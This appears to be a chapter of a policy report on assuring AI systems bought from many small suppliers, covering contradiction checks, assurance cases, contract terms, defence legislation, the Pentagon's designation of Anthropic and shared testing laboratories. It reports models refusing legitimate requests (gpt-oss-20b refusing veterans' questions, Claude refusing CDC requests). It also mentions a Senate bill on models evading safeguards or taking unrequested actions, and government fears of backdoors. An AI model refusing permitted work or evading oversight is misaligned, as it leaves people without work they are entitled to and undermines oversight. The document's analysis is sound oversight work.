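A buyer can also find some shared errors by looking for contradictions. The buyer can ask two models separately whether a report says the blade is safe to fly, and whether it says the blade is unsafe. If both models answer yes to both questions, they must share an error, and the buyer can see this without knowing the right answer. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, such contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted in their written answers. For the rest,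 both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so comparing their answers could not expose the mistake.

Limiting what a component can do protects against errors that no check anticipates. The maintenance model can be allowed to read reports and write summaries, but not to close a repair order or clear a helicopter to fly. The surrounding software must enforce these limits, because the model may mishandle an instruction just as it may mishandle any other input.

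The fallback needs testing as well. If the model goes offline, mechanics can read the original reports, but only if the unit still has enough mechanics. A railway signal can turn red if the system fails, but some jobs have no safe way to stop. A medic treating a casualty, for example, still needs an answer from another source.

### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

An *assurance case* is a structured argument that connects evidence to a claim about safety. It starts with the main claim, divides it into smaller ones and names the evidence for each. For the maintenance system, the main claim might be that no more than one report in 10,000 contains a safety fault that disappears without a mechanic seeing it. The evidence would come from several organisations:

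| Supporting claim | Evidence | Who provides it | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The army is running the version it tested | Hash and signature | Model company | An unsigned settings file |
| The model omits a safety fault from at most one summary in 1,000 | Test on 2,995 unseen reports | Army | A different mix of reports in war |
| The checking program catches 90% of omissions | Test with deleted faults | Second software company | Wording that is missing from its list |
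| Every blank or flagged summary reaches a mechanic | Tests of the whole system | Prime contractor | An update to the scheduling software |

These four claims don't yet support the conclusion. Multiplying one in 1,000 by the 10% of omissions that the checking program misses gives one in 10,000 only if the program catches the model's real omissions as reliably as it caught the deleted faults. Neither company can establish this fifth claim alone, because each has tested only its own product. Someone has to collect summaries in which the model itself omitted a fault and run the checking program on them. Such a gap is easier to find in a written argument than in a folder of separate certificates.

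If the army is 95% sure of each of the five claims, and the doubts are unrelated, it can be only about 77% sure that all five are true.

Assurance cases have failed badly when the people writing them assumed what they were supposed to show. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft, with QinetiQ, another defence company, as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's report of the official inquiry, found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the aircraft's main dangers. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ endorsed the work without reading BAE's reports. People at all the organisations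 involved had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe, so they treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise.

A buyer of AI from many companies can guard against this by making one person responsible for the whole case and asking a reviewer who did not help write it to look for ways the main claim could be false. The case also has to list unresolved hazards where the person approving the system will see them. It should tie each claim to specific component versions, because 40 components each updated monthly would produce about nine changes a week, and any of them could invalidate part of the argument.

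## Contracts, government powers and shared testing

An assurance case needs evidence that only suppliers can provide, such as the names of their base models and the results of tests that went badly. A supplier has little reason to collect or share this evidence if a careless rival's product sells for the same price. Buyers can change that through contracts and tests whose results other buyers accept. Governments can also exclude a supplier, sometimes for reasons other than reliability.

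### Why careful suppliers may leave the market

The economist George Akerlof described the problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using the example of second-hand cars. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't, so buyers offer only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average car on sale gets worse. Buyers then offer even less, and in the extreme case only bad cars remain.

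Suppose half the companies selling maintenance models are careful. A careful company spends $300,000 on a model that is worth $400,000 to the army, while a careless one spends $100,000 on a model worth $150,000. If the army can't tell them apart, it will pay at most the average value, $275,000. Careful companies would lose $25,000 on each sale, so they would leave the market, and the army could buy only the models worth $150,000. Careful companies would stay only if they made up at least 60% of the market.

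Testing can make this market work. If a mechanic's time costs $50 an hour, a 500-hour acceptance test costs $25,000. The army would have to test one model from a careless company for every one from a careful company, so each good model it finds would cost $50,000 in testing. That is half the $100,000 that the army and a careful company together gain from a sale.

In a study for the Alan Turing Institute focused on British national security, Powell and Oswald found that government bodies often understood the AI they were buying less well than the suppliers did. They concluded that suppliers needed stronger incentives to be open about their systems. Worries about copyright and intellectual property discouraged suppliers from disclosing where training data came from, and suppliers also lacked specific guidance on what the government required.

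### What a contract can demand

Akerlof pointed out that guarantees can help, because a good product costs less to guarantee than a bad one. Suppose the army pays $400,000 only to companies that promise a full refund if the model exceeds the agreed failure rate in its first year. A careful company with a 5% chance of having to pay the refund expects to pay $20,000 on average, and still makes a profit. A careless company with an 80% chance expects to pay $320,000. With the $100,000 it spent on the model, its expected costs are $420,000, which is more than the price.

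This works only if the company can pay. A careless start-up could spend the money, close within the year and refund nothing. The army could hold back part of the price until the year is over, but a careful start-up needs that money for wages.

A warranty is one of several terms that an AI buyer might want:

| Term | What the company would promise the army | Why a company of 20 people may struggle |
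|---|---|---|
| Access for testing | The weights, or enough use of a hosted model to run the army's own tests | The weights may be its only valuable asset |
| Disclosure of base models | The name, version and hash of every model it built on | Its own supplier may not disclose what is behind a hosted model |
| Notice of changes | 30 days' warning, with the new version's test results | Another firm may change the hosted model it relies on |
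| Warranty | A maximum failure rate on a stated mix of reports | It has tested too few cases to know the rate |
| Incident reports | Prompt warning of faults and break-ins, including those that affect other customers | It has no staff on call, and other customers may insist on secrecy |
| Liability | Payment for harm that a failure causes | One accident could cost more than the company is worth |

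Liability is the hardest of these for a small company to honour. AOG Technics' forged certificates cost its customers about nine times what they had paid for the parts, and a missed crack in a rotor blade could destroy a helicopter. A start-up that built on gpt-oss-20b couldn't recover the money from OpenAI, which released the model under an open-source licence without any warranty. The army could cap the company's liability and accept the remaining risk itself, or require insurance, which may be hard to get. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require explicit cover for those risks in government contracts with leading AI developers.

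Other terms are easier to put into practice. The company could deposit the model's weights with an independent custodian, who would release them to the army if the company closed. The army's testers could run the model on a machine that prevents copying. If the army buys through a prime contractor, it also has to make sure the contractor passes these terms down to the company that made the model.

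A start-up with five customers may face five different versions of each clause, and it probably has no lawyer on staff. Powell and Oswald recommended that the British government draft standard clauses to make suppliers more transparent. In the United States, the 2026 defence authorisation act requires the intelligence agencies' chief information officer to write model contract terms, including terms on data rights. Agencies don't have to use them, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*.

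### Foreign bans, planned standards and a Senate bill

Section 1532 of the same act bans the Defense Department from buying or using AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or AI under foreign influence or control. The ban covers the Chinese developer DeepSeek by name and also applies to contractors. The defence secretary can grant waivers case by case for research, training, evaluation and some national security work, such as counterterrorism.

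The ban makes base models especially important for a buyer with many small suppliers, because an American start-up can build its product on weights that a Chinese company has published. Checking the start-up's nationality therefore isn't enough. If the army has the product's weights, it can compare them with those of known Chinese models, though this would miss a model distilled from one of them. The ban also applies regardless of quality, so it could exclude a model that summarises maintenance reports better than any permitted one.

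In section 1533, Congress gave the department until June 2026 to set up a team for assessing AI models, and until June 2027 to complete a department-wide assessment framework. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and ethical principles, so it could fill the gap in the department's testing manual, which doesn't yet cover generative AI. An AI risk framework from the Biden administration listed prohibited and high-risk uses, but WilmerHale notes that Congress did not ask for a similar list. Without one, a start-up may find it hard to judge how much evidence its product will need.

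Section 1654 of the act limits how the department may buy AI for missile defence by prohibiting systems that depend on a subscription or pay-per-use service to engage a target.

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed new reporting duties for contractors whose commercial AI models the department already uses. Contractors would have to disclose, among other things, who has access to the models' weights and whether the models have evaded safeguards or taken actions nobody asked for (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). They would have to confirm at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate. They would also have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours, and a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour within seven days.

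The bill would cover only companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million, so a company of 20 people would almost certainly be exempt. The small company might still benefit if its base model came from a covered developer, but only if the department passed on the warnings it received. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

### The designation of Anthropic

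In March 2026 the Defense Department used two supply-chain laws against Anthropic, a company it had vetted for 18 months and cleared for Top Secret work. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the history. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It said that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

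On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designations followed on 3 March.

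Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Anthropic, set out the government's grounds in a four-page memo. He wrote that the company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, that the model might degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also cited the restrictions and what he called Anthropic's increasing hostility in the press. He accused the company of demanding an approval role in operations and of questioning the use of Claude in one of them. Michael later said the "approval role" referred to a suggestion that the department call Anthropic when it wanted an exception to a restriction. Before the designation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department that the company did not object to the operation in question.

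Anthropic answered that it couldn't do what Michael feared, because once it has delivered a model to the department's systems, it can't change the model, shut it down or see what users ask it. Cloud providers and the department test each new version before it replaces the old one. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The government offered no evidence against this account, and conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

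Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one designation on 27 August. She ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and that the department had failed to explain why less drastic measures wouldn't work. The designation was made under section 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin held that an open disagreement about contract terms didn't fit that definition. She noted that the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

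A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model could shut down unexpectedly and make a military operation fail. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim.

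The courts were interpreting different laws. The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully operating or controlling something, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant hostile actors who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor would count as a risk if it was able and willing to enforce restrictions that the department considered unreasonable.

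On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The second designation stands unless the full court reverses the ruling in this case too.

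### Whether the designation was about reliability

The government can fairly argue that a model fails if it refuses a legitimate task. EdgeRunner found that gpt-oss-20b refused nearly all of the veterans' questions. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access. An army that expects such refusals in combat has good reason to choose another model.

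The department can measure refusals by giving the model realistic tasks and counting how often it refuses. It already tested each version of Claude before use, and it did not explain in its record why those tests would miss drift or hidden biases. Lin found that the government's case rested on a loss of trust in Anthropic, not on anything specific to the company's technology.

The designation was also an odd defence against sabotage. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that government lawyers told the California court a contractor could still use Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system without violating the section 3252 designation. If Anthropic had wanted to sabotage the military, it could have tried through that software. The appeals court's reading of the other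 law avoids this objection because it doesn't require sabotage, but under that reading the dispute is about who controls the use of a model, not how often the model fails.

Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could simply have declined to buy Claude if the model didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The department replied in the California case that this wouldn't address cases where Anthropic was a subcontractor. That is a real difficulty for any buyer with a long supply chain, but the buyer's contracts with prime contractors can also name the models it won't accept. Lin noted that Michael's memo hadn't mentioned the subcontractor problem.

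The dispute could make suppliers less candid. Anthropic's warning that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons was the kind of information a buyer needs. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company, in asking for a rehearing, argued that American firms now risked punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The appeals court based its decision on the restrictions, not the warning, but a start-up with one large customer might not want to rely on that distinction. It could put the limit in its warranty instead. For example, the maintenance company could guarantee the model's failure rate only on peacetime reports and leave the army free to use it on battle damage at its own risk.

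### One test for many buyers

If 15 buyers each assess the same 200 suppliers, they carry out 3,000 assessments. If they accept one another's results, 200 are enough. If each assessment takes 500 hours, sharing results would cut the work from 1.5 million hours to 100,000. Sharing saves less if buyers have few suppliers in common. If each supplier sold to only three buyers, it would cut assessments from 600 to 200.

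Governments already share assessments of this kind for the security of IT products. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, approved laboratories test products against published requirements, and member countries recognise each other's certificates up to a certain level of scrutiny. FedRAMP, a US programme, lets federal agencies reuse one another's security reviews of cloud services. Claude received FedRAMP authorisation in June 2025, about nine months before the designation.

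Reliability is harder to certify once for everyone, because a failure rate applies only to the mix of work on which it was measured. A laboratory could check a model's file format and build records, and look for signs of a backdoor, on behalf of all 15 buyers. But a hospital can't learn from an army's results on helicopter reports how the same model handles discharge letters. If 400 of the 500 hours cover work that every buyer can use and 100 cover each buyer's own tasks, the total is 380,000 hours, about a quarter of what separate assessments would take.

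A shared laboratory could also protect test questions better than a supplier or a single buyer. It could keep thousands of maintenance reports secret, run each company's model on them offline and release only the score. It would still need to replace some of the reports regularly.

Sharing also means one mistake affects every buyer. If a laboratory has a 10% chance of passing a bad model, there is a 10% chance that all 15 buyers will accept it. With 15 independent assessments, at least one buyer would almost certainly reject the model, but the others would benefit only if that buyer told them. Judging by the history of counterfeit reporting, it might not. Having two laboratories assess each model independently would cut the chance of both passing a bad one to 1%, and would take 400 assessments instead of the 3,000 needed if every buyer tested separately.

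### How much scrutiny, and who pays for it

Scrutiny should depend on how a model will be used. A model that drafts canteen notices may need little more than a check that its files are safe. One that summarises maintenance reports needs an acceptance test, and for one that helps choose targets, the buyer also needs to examine the supplier and base model closely. A buyer can reduce the testing a model needs by designing the surrounding system to catch its mistakes.

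Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers, the companies whose models are no more than about a year behind the best. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential information and examine the whole company. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

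A company of 20 people would struggle to support an audit of this depth, and the proposal isn't aimed at such companies. But many small suppliers build on the same few base models. If 200 suppliers used ten base models, auditors could examine the ten developers thoroughly and give each supplier a narrower check of its fine-tuning, software and test results. The base-model developers would have to cooperate, and governments could require their cooperation when buying from them directly. Brundage and colleagues want governments to build audit requirements into procurement, with stricter ones for fields such as health and defence.

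As with CMMC audits, an assessor paid by the supplier has a reason to be lenient. A supplier can also try several laboratories and publish only the best result. The proposal would require auditors to disclose financial ties, use standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. It also recommends a body that could withdraw accreditation from poor auditors, like the US board that oversees the accountants who audit listed companies. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI and could gain business from such audits, although the safeguards would also constrain auditors.

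A simpler remedy is to let suppliers pay into a common fund, which picks a laboratory at random. The fee could still be a burden. A $25,000 test would cost a company of 20 people $1,250 per employee, and the total is about a quarter of the estimated cost of the company's first CMMC audit. If the 15 buyers paid instead, 200 tests would cost $5 million, or about $333,000 per buyer.

Governments could also pay for the tests, which would help start-ups that haven't yet made a sale. Free tests would attract some hopeless products, so the laboratory might run a short screening test first. Public funding doesn't guarantee independence either, because a government in a hurry to adopt AI can press for quick approvals or cut the laboratory's budget, as Hegseth did with the Pentagon's testing office.

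### Assurance methods for a small company

Powell and Oswald designed their method for buyers who rely on outside suppliers. The supplier and the buyer together fill in a *system card*, a document that serves as the assurance case. It covers the system's purpose, legal compliance, supply chain, performance, security and ethical risks, and what the parties must keep under review. Separate guidance would define good evidence and list approved ways of obtaining it. The buyer would need trained staff to judge the completed card, and contract clauses to obtain information that the supplier might otherwise withhold.

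This would suit a 20-person company fairly well, because the company would know in advance what the buyer wanted and could reuse much of one card for the next customer. The card would have gaps where the company didn't know how another firm had trained the base model, but the buyer would at least see them. A buyer with no relationship to the supplier could also fill in the card itself, though with less evidence.

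The method is largely untested. Powell and Oswald developed it from a literature review, their interviews and a workshop with 11 industry representatives, all between June and September 2023. They illustrated it with hypothetical cases and recommended testing it on real ones. Their research predates most of the language models and AI agents that small suppliers now sell.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tried out a prototype assessment process in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026). They charted who is responsible for each stage of an AI system's life and wrote interview questions for each of those people. Assessors compare the answers, data, models and test results against a table of good practice, then write a report recommending improvements. The researchers call this *assurance* to distinguish it from an audit, which they associate with finding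 faults after a system is in use.

The researchers applied the prototype to a tool that labels business documents at a large private company and to one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. The prototype revealed problems specific to each system, and the researchers concluded that it was usable in both organisations.

These trials are encouraging but small. The researchers ran both themselves, so the results don't show whether other assessors would reach the same conclusions. The assessors found some problems, but the trials don't show how many they missed. The paper assumes that a good development process leads to a better system, and acknowledges that proving this would take long-term studies in several fields.

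The prototype helps small companies because its materials are free and an assessor can start with interviews. There would be few people to interview, though, and if one engineer chose the data, trained the model and tested it, nobody else might be able to contradict a mistaken account. The assessor could check the engineer's claims against saved test results and ask maintenance crews how the model performs in use. An assessor who recommends changes and later returns to review them is partly judging their own advice, so a buyer with a high-risk use should send someone else for the second visit.
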